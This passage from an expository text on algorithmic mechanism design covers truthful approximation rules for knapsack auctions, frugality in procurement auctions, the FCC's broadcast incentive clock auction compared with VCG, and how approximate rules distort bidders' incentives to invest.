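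If bidder 3 reported 10, it would rank above bidder 2, and SmartGreedy would serve bidders 1 and 3 together. Welfare would rise to 10, but bidder 3's price would still be 3. Bidder 3 would gain 2 from this improvement under the VCG formula, but nothing under a threshold price.

Mu’alem and Nisan (2002), in *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions*, developed techniques for building monotone rules when only the bidders' values are private. One of their rules, MaxGreedy, runs two greedy procedures, one in order of value and one in order of value per unit of size, skipping bidders that do not fit. The seller keeps the better result. MaxGreedy also guarantees at least half of the highest possible welfare. In the example above, it serves bidders 1 and 3 and charges bidder 3 its VCG price of 1.

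All of these rules choose the efficient winners, A and B, in the small knapsack auction with A, B and C, but they charge different prices:

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Seller collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient rule (VCG) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Greedy rule that skips bidders that do not fit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmartGreedy | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| MaxGreedy | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The prices differ because the rules allocate differently at lower reports. If A reported 4.2, SmartGreedy would rank B first and C second, stop at C, and serve C alone because C is worth more than B. The greedy rule that skips bidders would pass over C and still serve A, even if A reported almost nothing.

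Choosing whichever of two monotone rules gives the higher total value does not always produce a monotone rule. Suppose one rule always serves X, and also serves Y, worth 10, but only while X reports less than 5. The other rule always serves Z, worth 12. When X reports 4, the first rule yields 14 and the seller picks it. When X reports 6, the first rule yields 6, so the seller picks the second and X loses. Mu'alem and Nisan ruled out such cases by requiring bitonicity, which means that as a bidder's report rises, the rule's total value must not rise while the bidder is losing and must not fall while the bidder is winning.

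### Coming within 1% of the optimum

Better algorithms for the knapsack problem start from an exact method that is fast when all values are small whole numbers. It builds a table of the least capacity needed to reach each possible total value. If 50 bidders have values up to 100, the table needs only 5,000 entries. For larger values, the seller can round first, which keeps the table small and loses little welfare. According to *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018), an algorithm that Ibarra and Kim published in 1975 guarantees 99% of the highest welfare in reasonable time but is not monotone.

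The problem is how the algorithm chooses its rounding step. *Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial AC Electric Power Allocation* (2014) explains that the step depends on the highest value, so the highest bidder can change how the seller rounds the other bidders' values. Suppose the seller rounds every report down to a multiple of one tenth of the highest report. Bidder X reports 10 and fits together with five small bidders who report 1 each. The seller could instead choose Y and Z, who report 7 each. The step is 1, so rounding changes no report and X's group wins by 15 to 14.

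If X raises its report to 10.5, the step becomes 1.05. The five small reports then round down to zero, so X's group has 10 steps. Y and Z round down to 6 steps each, for a total of 12, so X loses because it raised its report.

Briest, Krysta and Vöcking (2011), in *Approximation Techniques for Utilitarian Mechanism Design*, solve this with a scheme they first presented in 2005. The scheme uses a series of rounding steps that do not depend on the bidders' reports. With $n$ bidders and an allowed loss of $\varepsilon$, the seller does the following for each whole number $\ell \ge 0$.

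1. It lowers any report above $2^{\ell+1}$ to that amount.
2. It rounds every report down to a multiple of $\varepsilon 2^\ell / n$.
3. It finds the best group exactly for these rounded reports.

The seller then serves the group with the highest rounded total. It can stop increasing $\ell$ once every report rounds down to zero.

This rule is monotone because a bidder can no longer affect how the seller rounds other reports. If a winner raises its report, the rounded total of every group without it stays the same at every step size, while the total of the winning group stays the same or rises. So no group without the bidder can overtake the winning group, as long as the seller breaks ties consistently.

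The guarantee follows from the step size for which the highest report lies between $2^\ell$ and $2^{\ell+1}$. With this step size, the seller lowers no report in the first step, and rounding lowers each report by less than $\varepsilon 2^\ell / n$, or less than $\varepsilon 2^\ell$ in total. This loss is at most $\varepsilon$ times the highest report, which is at most the highest welfare. So the efficient group's rounded total is at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the highest welfare. The seller serves a group with at least this rounded total, and the group's true value is at least as high.

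Computing time is polynomial in the number of bidders and $1/\varepsilon$, so a seller can narrow the price band by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$. To find a winner's price, the seller can rerun the rule with different reports for that winner, halving the range of possible thresholds each time. Finding a price to the nearest dollar in a million-dollar range takes about 20 reruns. Wilkens and Sivan credit Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins with a method that needs only one run for any monotone rule, as Wilkens and Sivan's own method does for VCG prices.

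A monotone rule can stop being monotone when a seller uses it repeatedly. Chekuri and Gamzu (2009), in *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing*, show this for a seller that fills several knapsacks one after another with MaxGreedy. Scaled to whole numbers, their example has two knapsacks of capacity 4 and six bidders:

| Bidders | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | 11 |
| One | 3 | 15 |
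| One | 1 | 5 |
| Two | 4 | 19 |

MaxGreedy puts the two bidders worth 11 in the first knapsack, for 22, and the bidders worth 15 and 5 in the second, for 20. If the smallest bidder raises its report from 5 to 6, it moves to the top of the ranking by value per unit of size and leaves room for only one of the bidders worth 11. Their reported values total 17, which is below 19, so MaxGreedy fills each knapsack with one of the largest bidders, and the smallest bidder loses.

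Chekuri and Gamzu avoid this with "loser-independent" rules, under which a losing bidder who raises its report either wins or leaves the outcome unchanged. They proved that a slightly modified version of the scheme by Briest and colleagues has this property. Using it to fill the knapsacks one after another is truthful and guarantees nearly half of the maximum welfare, or about 63% if the knapsacks are identical.

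### Making any algorithm truthful

The rules above are monotone by design. Researchers have also looked for a general method that converts any approximation algorithm into a truthful mechanism with the same guarantee, using the algorithm only by running it on chosen inputs.

Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov's *Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation* (2009) gives a method for turning any allocation algorithm into a mechanism that is truthful in dominant strategies when each bidder wants one publicly known set of goods. The approximation guarantee worsens by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the highest value.

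In 2012 Shuchi Chawla, Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier proved that no general conversion of this kind can preserve the worst-case guarantee of every algorithm, even approximately and even for single-value bidders. For truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy, the allocation rule must be monotone in each bidder's report, whatever the others report. Changing the outcome for one combination of reports to restore monotonicity for one bidder also changes what the other bidders receive, which may break monotonicity for them.

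An approximation algorithm can be converted into a truthful mechanism if the seller accepts truthfulness on average and knows the distribution of values. Hartline and Lucier (2009), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, showed how to do this for single-value bidders with independent values. The seller first works out each bidder's average chance of winning at each value and finds the ranges where this chance falls as the value rises. The seller then replaces any report in such a range with a random value drawn from the same range and runs the algorithm.

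For example, suppose a bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and the algorithm serves it with these average chances:

| Value | Chance under the algorithm | Chance after the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 |

The chance of winning drops at a value of 2, so the seller replaces any report between 1 and 3 with a random number from that range. Every such report then wins with probability 0.6, and the average allocation is monotone. By the payment formula, a bidder with a value of 3.5 pays 1.6 on average.

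The conversion does not reduce average welfare. For values between 1 and 3, the original algorithm produced average welfare of $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ in the lower half of the range and $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1$ in the upper half, or 1.1 overall. After the conversion, the average is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, because higher values win more often than before.

Because the replacement values have the same distribution as the original ones, the other bidders notice no difference on average, and the seller can repair the rule for each bidder separately. In practice the seller has to estimate the chances of winning by running the algorithm on many sampled reports, which lowers welfare by an amount the seller can make as small as it likes.

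The conversion preserves average welfare, but the mechanism may lose the algorithm's worst-case guarantee. A bidder with a value of 2.9 may compete as though its value were 1.1 and lose to a rival it should have beaten. Also, honest reporting is a bidder's best strategy only if the seller's beliefs about values are correct. Dughmi, Hartline, Kleinberg and Niazadeh extended the conversion to bidders with many private numbers in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017).

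VCG payments work with allocation rules that always pick the best from a fixed set of lotteries. *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019) proves that no fast general method can convert algorithms into such rules, even for single-value bidders whose values come from a known distribution.

Goals other than welfare can be harder to approximate truthfully. *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2023) constructs an artificial objective for which a fast algorithm reaches half of the optimum, but no fast truthful mechanism guarantees any fraction of it, under standard complexity assumptions. For welfare in auctions of identical units, the same paper presents a truthful mechanism that comes as close to the optimum as the seller likes. The mechanism covers bidders who would accept various quantities, provided that those with higher private values are always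 willing to pay more for extra units.

For single-value bidders, Hartline and Lucier note that the best dominant-strategy mechanisms match the best algorithms in the most studied problems. Ron and colleagues show that requiring truthfulness can lower the welfare a mechanism can guarantee when bidders have many private values. They consider three bidders, one who wants a single set of goods and two who never value a package at more than the total value of its parts. If the bidders can exchange only a moderate amount of information, a procedure that ignores incentives can reach half of the highest welfare, but a deterministic truthful mechanism cannot guarantee more than about 0.366 of it.

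The number comes from the price $p$ that the mechanism sets for the first bidder's set. Let $c$ be the most that the other two could get from all the goods. The mechanism cannot tell whether they would still get $c$ from the goods outside the set or almost nothing. If the first bidder's value is just above $p$, it wins, and welfare may be only $p$ when $c$ was possible. If its value is just below $p$, it loses. Without an enormous exchange of information, the mechanism can then count on only $c/2$ from the other two, when $c + p$ was possible. The best price makes the two fractions equal:

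$$\frac{p}{c} = \frac{c/2}{c + p},$$

which gives $p \approx 0.366\,c$. The VCG price would be about $c$ if the others need the first bidder's set and 0 if they do not.

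## Comparing simpler procurement auctions with VCG

A buyer can compare a simpler truthful auction with VCG on the total cost or value that the winning sellers give up and on how much the buyer pays. VCG minimizes the first, but its payments can be very high.

### How much VCG can overpay

Suppose a buyer wants to send data between two cities through a network in which a different firm owns each link. One route has $k$ links that cost their owners nothing to provide. The other is a single link that costs its owner 1. VCG chooses the first route. Each of its owners could have reported a cost of up to 1 and still won, so VCG pays each of them 1, or $k$ in total. With 100 links the buyer pays 100, although the owner of the single link would have carried the data for 1.

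In general, VCG pays each link on the winning route its own cost plus the whole gap between the two routes. If the winning route $P$ has $k$ links and costs $c(P)$, and the only other route $Q$ costs $c(Q)$, the buyer pays

$$c(P) + k\,\big(c(Q) - c(P)\big).$$

If a route has ten links that cost 1 each and the only other route costs 11, a buyer using VCG pays 20, a premium of 10 over the cost of the cheapest route. Archer and Tardos described this premium in *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002) and looked for truthful mechanisms that avoid it. In *Frugality in path auctions*, Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz proved that under any truthful mechanism, the buyer can end up paying the cost of the cheapest route plus half of VCG's premium. The worst cases include networks with two separate routes that have the same number of links. When the routes have different numbers of links, a buyer can pay much less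 than under VCG.

### The frugality ratio

Measuring overpayment requires a reasonable payment to compare with. The winners' own costs are too low a standard, since even a one-item auction has to pay the second-lowest cost. Early work compared the payments with the cost of the cheapest team that shares no member with the winning one, but such a team may not exist. For example, suppose four towns W, X, Y and Z lie in a line, with free links between neighbours and two more links, W–Y and X–Z, that cost 1 each. The cheapest route from W to Z uses all three free links. A buyer can avoid any one of them, but not all three.

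Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, in *Beyond VCG*, proposed comparing the payments with those in a first-price auction, where the buyer chooses the team with the lowest total bid and pays each winner what it bid. They assume that the cheapest team wins and that its members raise their bids until none can go higher without losing to some other team. The benchmark, written $\nu(c)$ for costs $c$, is the lowest total the buyer could pay in such a situation. The frugality ratio of a truthful mechanism with total payments $p(c)$ is then the worst case over all costs:

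$$\phi = \sup_c \frac{p(c)}{\nu(c)}.$$

When $k$ free links compete with one link that costs 1, the owners' bids add up to 1 however they divide it, so the benchmark is 1. VCG pays $k$, so its ratio is $k$. In the four-town example, the benchmark is also 1, because the owner of X–Y can bid 1 while the owners of W–X and Y–Z bid 0. VCG pays 1 for each of the three free links, or 3 in total.

Karlin and colleagues proved that VCG has a ratio of 1 exactly when the buyer can always swap between teams one member at a time, a structure called a matroid. Examples include buying any three of ten identical items and connecting a group of towns with as few links as possible. If $n$ towns form a ring, the buyer needs all but one of the $n$ links. When one link costs 1 and the others are free, VCG pays 1 for each of the $n-1$ free links, and so would the buyer in a first-price auction. The link that costs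 1 can replace any one of the free links but never two at once, so each owner of a free link can ask for 1.

To choose between two separate routes, Karlin and colleagues suggested multiplying each route's cost by the square root of its number of links and picking the route with the lower result. Suppose again that 100 free links compete with one link that costs 1. The long route wins if its total cost is at most 0.1, so each owner receives 0.1 and the buyer pays 10. If the single link is free and the long route costs 1, the single link would win at any cost up to 10, so its owner receives 10, whereas VCG would pay 1. The new rule therefore has a ratio of 10, compared with 100 for VCG.

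The rule saves money compared with VCG by sometimes choosing the route with the higher cost. If the 100 links cost 0.5 in total, the rule picks the single link, which costs 1, and pays 5 for it. VCG would pick the 100 links and pay 50.5 in total.

For larger networks, Karlin and colleagues first find the two routes with the lowest total cost that share no link, then apply the square-root rule to each stretch between the points where the routes meet. This comes within a factor of about 2.8 of the best possible ratio on every network. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (Chen, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) gives a more general method and proves that no truthful mechanism has a lower ratio for buying routes, apart from mechanisms with payments too erratic to use in practice. The buyer first sets aside sellers who do not affect the competition, then draws a diagram that joins two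 sellers if it must buy from at least one of them. Each seller gets a weight proportional to the sum of the weights of the sellers joined to it, and the buyer divides each bid by the seller's weight. In the example, the single link has a weight of 10 and each of the 100 links a weight of 1, which gives the square-root rule again.

The same method applies to the vertex cover problem, in which, for example, a museum must station a guard at one or both ends of every corridor. Finding the cheapest set of guards is NP-hard, so VCG is impractical. *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover* gives a fast truthful mechanism, and *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts* (2009) gives one whose frugality ratio is within a factor of 2 of the best possible. Chen and colleagues' method achieves the best possible ratio if no three guard posts are all connected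 to one another by corridors.

More recent work lowers payments by replacing truthfulness with a weaker condition. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) requires that a lie improve neither the best nor the worst outcome a bidder could face, but allows it to help in cases between the two. The buyer can then make a large payment for only a few combinations of bids, which the paper calls golden tickets, and pay little otherwise. One such mechanism pays at most twice the cost of the second-best solution, provided that every bidder could win as part of a team.

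### How the television auction worked

The most thorough comparison between VCG and a simpler procurement auction concerns the television auction mentioned earlier, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran in 2016 and 2017. The FCC paid 175 broadcasters about $10 billion for their broadcasting rights and sold the cleared frequencies to wireless companies for $19.8 billion. Congress had guaranteed every station that stayed on air an interference-free channel, though not necessarily its old one, so no single station could block the plan by refusing to sell.

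VCG would have bought the set of stations with the lowest total value whose removal let the others fit. No one could calculate this outcome accurately enough to set prices, so the FCC used a descending clock auction. A simplified version works as follows.

1. The FCC offers each station an opening price for its broadcasting rights. A station that refuses stays on air and receives no money.
2. The software takes the remaining stations one at a time and looks for a way to fit the station into the available channels together with every station that has already refused.
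3. If it finds one, the FCC lowers that station's price. The station can accept the new price or leave the auction for good and keep broadcasting.
4. If the software finds no way to fit the station, or runs out of time, the price freezes. The station will sell at the last price it accepted.
5. The auction ends when every station has either left or has a frozen price.

Each station's price was a common clock price multiplied by the station's score. The clock started at 900 dollars and fell by at least 9 dollars a round. A station's score rose with the number of other stations it could interfere with, because such stations are hard to fit in. The score also rose with the number of viewers, so the FCC offered less to small stations, which it expected to accept less.

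The three bidders from the small knapsack auction can serve as stations. A has a value of 6, B has a value of 5, and only one channel is left. A and B are far enough apart to share it, but C lies between them and interferes with both. The buyer must therefore buy either C alone or both A and B. Suppose C's price is always twice the others', because C interferes with two stations and they each interfere with one. If C's value is 9, A leaves first, when its price falls below 6. C no longer fits, so its price freezes at 12. B can share the channel with A, so its price keeps falling until it leaves too. The table compares this auction with VCG for three possible values of C:

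| C's value | VCG buys | VCG pays | Clock auction buys | Clock auction pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | C | 11 | C | 12 |
| 11.8 | A and B | 12.6 | C | 12 |
| 13 | A and B | 15 | A and B | 13 |

In the second case, the clock auction takes a station worth 11.8 off the air, although A and B together are worth only 11. Milgrom and Segal note that no choice of scores makes the clock auction efficient for all values in an example like this one.

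### What the clock auction offers that VCG does not

Milgrom and Segal show that clock auctions, despite the lost value, have several properties that VCG lacks. A station owner needs to know only that the price it is offered can never rise and that it can leave whenever the price falls. Even an owner who does not understand or trust the other rules should stay while the price is above its value and leave once the price is below. In laboratory experiments, people often misreport their values in sealed second-price auctions but bid truthfully when a price moves step by step.

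Clock auctions also make collusion harder, whereas VCG does not rule it out. In a clock auction, no group of bidders can all gain by departing from truthful bidding. Winners keep their values private. When C's value is 13, A and B each accept a price of 6.5, and nobody learns how much less they would have taken.

A clock auction can also keep to a budget by continuing to lower its prices. If a buyer cancelled a VCG auction whenever it became too expensive, A and B would have a reason to lie, since each could lower the other's price, and so prevent the cancellation, by reporting a higher value. The FCC needed the revenue from its sales to cover its purchases. It fell short three times, and each time it planned to clear fewer channels and resumed the bidding.

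Other researchers fix the budget in advance and look for the truthful mechanism that buys the most value within it. This is hard when a purchase adds less value the more the buyer already has, and can even lower the total value. According to *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (2026), the best known mechanisms for that case guarantee about 8.6% of the optimal value if they are randomized and 1.6% if they are deterministic.

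Finally, the clock auction stays truthful even when its software runs out of time. The FCC's auction had to check about 75,000 times whether a station would fit. If a check isn't finished in time, the station's price freezes too early and the buyer may overpay, but the station still has no reason to change its bids.

### Simulations against VCG

Milgrom and Segal worked with the computer scientists Neil Newman and Kevin Leyton-Brown to compare the two auctions on a region small enough for an exact calculation. They started with seven stations in New York City and added every station that could interfere with one of them, then every station that could interfere with one of those. This gave 202 stations, worth 13.3 billion dollars in total, in one of the most crowded parts of the country. Each auction had to clear 21 channels, the FCC's first target. They drew the stations' values at random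 five times from a published model and ran both auctions on each set.

| | VCG | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|
| Value of stations taken off air | The minimum | 0.8–10.0% above the minimum, 5% on average |
| Payments to stations | Higher | 14–30% below VCG, 24% on average |
| Processor time per run | More than 90 days | 1.5 hours |

The first row is a stricter test than the share of welfare achieved, which was used earlier for approximate rules. If the efficient choice took stations worth 3 billion dollars off air and left 10.3 billion, a 5% larger loss would be an extra 150 million, or about 1.5% of the value left on air. Even by the stricter measure, the clock auction came close to the optimum. It could also handle the whole country in about six hours of processor time.

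*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) reports a larger test that gave almost the same averages as these five runs. It used 218 stations around New York and 20 sets of values. On average, the clock auction lost 4.8% more value than VCG and paid 24% less. The result depended on good software for checking whether a station would fit. With a simple checker that never moves a station once it has a channel, the auction paid 1.74 times as much and lost 1.37 times as much value as with the FCC's own checker, SATFC.

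*Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2017) compared an auction using the FCC's scores with one that offered every station the same price. The scores reduced payments by 31% but increased the value lost by about 2%.

#### Why the payments can differ

VCG and the clock auction are both truthful, and both pay nothing to stations that stay on air. Revenue equivalence applies only to mechanisms with the same allocation rule, and these two use different rules. Their threshold prices can therefore differ even when they buy the same stations.

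When C's value is 13 in the three-station example, both auctions buy A and B. VCG pays A 8, because A and B together would be worth less than C as long as A's value was below 8. The clock auction pays A only 6.5, because A would leave before C if its value were higher. The buyer saves 1.5 on A because the clock auction would buy the wrong station if A's value were between 6.5 and 8. If it were 7, for example, the clock auction would buy C, worth 13, instead of A and B, worth 12 together.

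Small inefficiencies can therefore bring large savings, much as a seller can raise revenue by setting a reserve price that sacrifices some efficiency. Under the conditions of Krishna and Perry's theorem, no efficient auction could have paid less than VCG on average, so the 24% saving required some inefficiency. The efficiency loss was small because the clock auction only sometimes bought the wrong stations, while it paid lower prices for most of the stations it bought.

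#### Limits of the comparison

The simulations assume that every station has a separate owner who bids truthfully. But investors had bought several stations in some areas before the auction, and an owner of several stations can gain by holding one back. Suppose three stations worth 10, 8 and 6 all interfere with each other, and only one channel is left. With separate owners and equal prices, the station worth 10 leaves the auction first, and the buyer pays 10 for each of the other two. A firm that owned both of those would gain 6. If the firm refused an offer of 15 for the station worth 8, the other two prices would freeze at 15. The firm would then gain 9 on the station worth 6, and the buyer would pay 30 instead of 20.

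New York is also a single, unusually dense region, and the values came from a model. The simulations left out another option stations had in the real auction, which was to accept a smaller payment and move to a less desirable channel in the very high frequency (VHF) band. Milgrom and Segal had a stake in the result because they were on the team that advised the FCC on the design, and Newman and Leyton-Brown had helped build the checker.

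Clock auctions have no comparable guarantee in the worst case. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2022) considers a seller that must serve either one particular bidder or any group of the others. If the seller knows nothing about the values and uses no lotteries, no clock auction can guarantee a fixed fraction of the highest welfare as the number of bidders grows. This is because the seller learns a bidder's exact value only when the bidder leaves, so it cannot tell the total value of the remaining bidders. The paper also shows that knowing the distribution of values, or using lotteries, gives much better guarantees. The good results around New York therefore reflect the stations and the scores used there and may not carry over to other auctions.

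### Judging designs without a VCG outcome

Researchers had no VCG outcome for the whole country to compare with. In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (2024), Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues compared versions of the clock auction with each other. They drew a set of station values, ran two designs on it, and calculated the ratio of the value lost under one to the value lost under the other. Dividing both losses by the unknown minimum loss would not change this ratio. The method shows which of two designs is better but not how far either is from the optimum.

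The study covered 1,813 stations, usually with 50 sets of values for each design. It used two models of station values. The older one, also used for the New York simulations, estimates a station's value from its cash flow and the prices of past station sales. Newman and colleagues built the newer one from the actual bids, which the FCC released two years after the auction. The newer model predicted participation more accurately. In the actual auction, 930 UHF stations (ultra-high frequency, the band the FCC was clearing) took part, while the newer model predicted about 877 and the older one about 1,416.

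The table shows how three changes would have affected the average outcome. The first row concerns the option of moving to a VHF channel. The second compares starting with too high a target and lowering it three times, as the FCC did, with starting at the right target. The third replaces the FCC's scores with equal ones.

| Change to the design | Payments, older model | Payments, newer model | Value lost, older model | Value lost, newer model |
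|---|---|---|---|---|
| No VHF option | +23% | +32% | +5% | +12% |
| Four stages instead of one | +50% | +19% | +26% | +14% |
| Equal scores for all stations | About +50% | −12% | About +25% | −6% |

The VHF option saved money under both models, but the simulations assume that each station takes the best offer in every round. Truthful bidding is no longer obviously best with that option, because a station's bid for a VHF channel can fail when the band is full.

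The extra stages did harm because stations that left the auction in an early stage kept their right to a channel later, even if a different set of stations would have suited the new target better. Newman and colleagues propose selling the frequencies first and ending each purchasing stage as soon as its cost exceeds the revenue. In their simulations, this came within about 1% of an auction that started with the right target. It would also have saved time. In the real auction, the cost passed 50 billion dollars in the first round of the first purchasing stage, but the stage ran for a month and reached 86 billion. Wireless companies then offered only 23 billion.

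The SATFC software did better than the best general-purpose alternative in every simulation, under every set of assumptions. Replacing SATFC with that alternative raised both payments and value lost by 22% to 45% on average. When Newman and colleagues let SATFC use up to an hour per round, the value lost fell by only about 1%.

The benefits of the scores were less robust. Under the older model, when stations could move to VHF channels, the scores reduced both payments and value lost. Under the newer model, the FCC's scores did worse on both measures, on average, than each of the three alternatives Newman and colleagues tried. The small stations that had opposed the scores as unfair may therefore have accepted lower opening prices for no overall saving. All the direct comparisons with VCG used the older model, so the 24% saving around New York may also depend on it.

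## Investment before the auction

So far, every bidder has had a fixed value, but many bidders can change theirs before the auction. An airline that buys larger planes can carry more passengers, so it gains more from each runway slot. Because investment costs money, we judge an allocation by its net welfare, the total value of the bidders served minus the cost of investment.

### Why VCG rewards the right investments

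Under VCG, a truthful bidder's utility is the highest possible total value minus $W_0$, the highest total value the others could reach without that bidder. The bidder cannot change $W_0$, so if it pays $c$ to raise its value, its profit changes by exactly as much as net welfare (total value minus $c$), and it gains exactly when net welfare rises.

In the small knapsack auction, A and B win with a total value of 11, and C, whose value is 9, would have to pay 11 to win. Suppose C can raise its value to 13. If this costs 1.5, C wins, pays 11 and gains 0.5, and net welfare rises from 11 to 11.5. If it costs 3, C loses 1 by investing, and net welfare falls to 10.

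The same is true of an investment that makes a bidder smaller. If C could fit into 1 unit of capacity instead of 2, the seller would serve A and C for a total of 15. C would pay $11 - 6 = 5$ for something worth 9 to it, so it would gain 4 before the cost of shrinking. Total value would also rise by 4, from 11 to 15.

The literature traces this property to Rogerson (1992), *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem*, which studies people who invest before agreeing on a joint decision. They may invest too little because they may have to give up part of the return in bargaining. Rogerson showed that contracts can solve this problem under several assumptions about who knows what. According to Tomoeda (2018), *Efficient Investments in the Implementation Problem*, Rogerson's result covers every efficient mechanism that is truthful at least on average. Each such mechanism has an equilibrium in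 which everyone invests efficiently.

*Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns* (Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers, 2015) proves that an efficient mechanism leads to efficient investment only if it is truthful. The VCG-nearest payments used in some spectrum auctions are not truthful and can discourage efficient investment. If everyone reports honestly in the small knapsack auction, A pays half of its report plus 2, so it keeps only half of any increase in its value. Suppose A could raise its value from 6 to 8 at a cost of 1.5. Net welfare would rise by 0.5, but A would lose 0.5 and so would not invest.

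### The externality of an allocation rule

Truthful mechanisms that are not efficient can also give bidders the wrong incentive to invest. Akbarpour and colleagues measure the error with what they call the algorithmic externality. When bidder $i$'s value changes, this is the change in its payment plus the change in the total value the other bidders receive:

$$E = \Delta p_i + \Delta \sum_{j \ne i} b_j x_j.$$

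The payment goes to the seller, so $E$ is the total effect on everyone except the investor. Net welfare therefore changes by the investor's extra profit plus $E$. Under VCG, the payment rises by exactly what the others lose, so $E$ is always zero.

The externality depends only on the allocation rule. By the payment formula, two truthful mechanisms with the same rule charge a bidder the same amount, except for a term that the bidder's report cannot change, and that term cancels when we take the difference. So a seller that dislikes the investments its rule encourages cannot correct them by choosing different truthful payments.

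Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Incentives in Near-Optimal Mechanisms*, give an example with a capacity of 20 and the greedy rule that ranks bidders by value per unit of size:

| Bidder | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 |

The rule serves bidders 1 and 2 for a total value of 22. Bidder 3 can pay 1 to raise its value to 14, which would rank it first and leave too little room for anyone else. Its threshold price is 12.1, so it gains $14 - 12.1 - 1 = 0.9$ by investing. But net welfare falls from 22 to $14 - 1 = 13$. The seller receives 12.1 more and the other bidders lose 22, so the externality is −9.9.

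If a change in a bidder's value has a nonzero externality, the bidder will make the wrong investment choice for some cost of making that change. For example, suppose a change would raise the bidder's profit by 5 and welfare by 3, before subtracting its cost. If the change costs 4, the bidder will invest and net welfare will fall by 1.

Akbarpour and colleagues proved that the externality is zero everywhere only if the rule always reaches the same welfare as some maximal-in-range rule, which finds the best allocation within a fixed set. With zero externalities, a bidder's payment must rise by exactly what the others lose, which is the VCG formula. Nisan and Ronen had already shown that truthful mechanisms with VCG payments must match a maximal-in-range rule in this way, though their proof required values to have no upper limit.

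In the small knapsack auction, a seller that commits to serving only one bidder chooses C, whose value is 9. If B can pay 2 to raise its value from 5 to 12, it will do so, because it then wins, pays 9 and gains 1 after the cost of the investment. Net welfare rises from 9 to 10, so the investment is the right choice when the seller serves only one bidder. A seller that used the whole capacity would serve A as well as B, for a net welfare of 16.

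### How a 99% guarantee can fall to zero

A nearly efficient rule can still lead to very bad investments. To measure this, Akbarpour and colleagues consider one bidder that invests to maximise its own profit. The guarantee with investment is the worst-case ratio of the resulting net welfare to the highest possible net welfare. It cannot exceed the ordinary approximation guarantee, because the worst case includes situations where the bidder has no way to invest.

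Their example uses a rule that looks for one dominant bidder. If the highest value is at least 99% of the sum of all the bidders' values, the seller serves only that bidder. Otherwise, it finds the efficient allocation. The rule is monotone and always reaches at least 99% of the highest welfare. Suppose the capacity is 1 and there are three bidders, where $\varepsilon$ is a very small positive number:

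| Bidder | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | $\varepsilon$ |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The seller serves A and B, which fit exactly. A wins with any positive report, so its price is 0 and its profit is $\varepsilon$. Now suppose A can spend 200 to raise its value to $200 + 2\varepsilon$. This doubles its profit to $2\varepsilon$, so it invests. Its value is now more than 99% of the total, and the seller drops B. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the results are:

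| | Served | Total value | Cost | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does not invest | A and B | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| A invests, 99% rule | A | 200.02 | 200 | 0.02 |
| A invests, efficient rule | A and B | 201.02 | 200 | 1.02 |

After the investment, the rule still reaches 99.5% of the highest total value. But subtracting the cost of the investment leaves only $2\varepsilon$ out of a possible $1 + 2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the guarantee with investment is 0.

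An investment of 200 that returns a profit of 0.01 is unusual, and Akbarpour and colleagues call the example extreme. But a rule that required 99.99% instead of 99% would fail in the same way with a larger investment.

The problem comes from measuring the error as a percentage of a total that the investor can inflate. Hatfield and colleagues measure it as an amount instead, and show that how far a mechanism falls short of being truthful or efficient corresponds to how far it falls short of inducing efficient investment. They conclude that double auctions and auctions that charge everyone the same price lead to approximately efficient investment in large markets.

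A short argument gives a bound of this kind for bidders that either win or lose. Suppose a truthful rule's welfare is never more than $L$ below the highest possible, and losers pay nothing. By the same reasoning as for the price band in the earlier section, a bidder's price is within $L$ of its VCG price. This price error can lead the investor to a choice that reduces net welfare by at most $L$, and the allocation loses at most another $L$. The total loss is at most $2L$, however large the investment. The 99% rule in the example above has no such bound, because 1% of the total grows with A's value. Sellers would prefer a fixed bound, but according to Akbarpour and colleagues, such guarantees are usually unattainable for problems that are hard to compute.

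### When a guarantee survives investment

Some approximate rules keep their guarantee when a bidder can invest. On the same numbers, SmartGreedy serves only B, because C comes next in the ranking and does not fit. To win, A would have to rank above C, which requires a value above 0.4. The investment of 200 would leave A with a loss, so A does not invest, and net welfare is 1 out of a possible $1 + 2\varepsilon$.

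The difference lies in what happens when a winning bidder raises its value. Akbarpour and colleagues call a change in a bidder's value "confirming" if it favours the outcome the bidder already has. For bidders that either win or lose, this means a rise in a winner's value or a fall in a loser's. Under a monotone rule, a confirming change alters neither the bidder's outcome nor its payment, so the externality is the change in the other bidders' total value. A fall in that total is a confirming negative externality. In the example, A wins at a value of 0.01 and still wins at 200.02, but the others' total value falls by 1.

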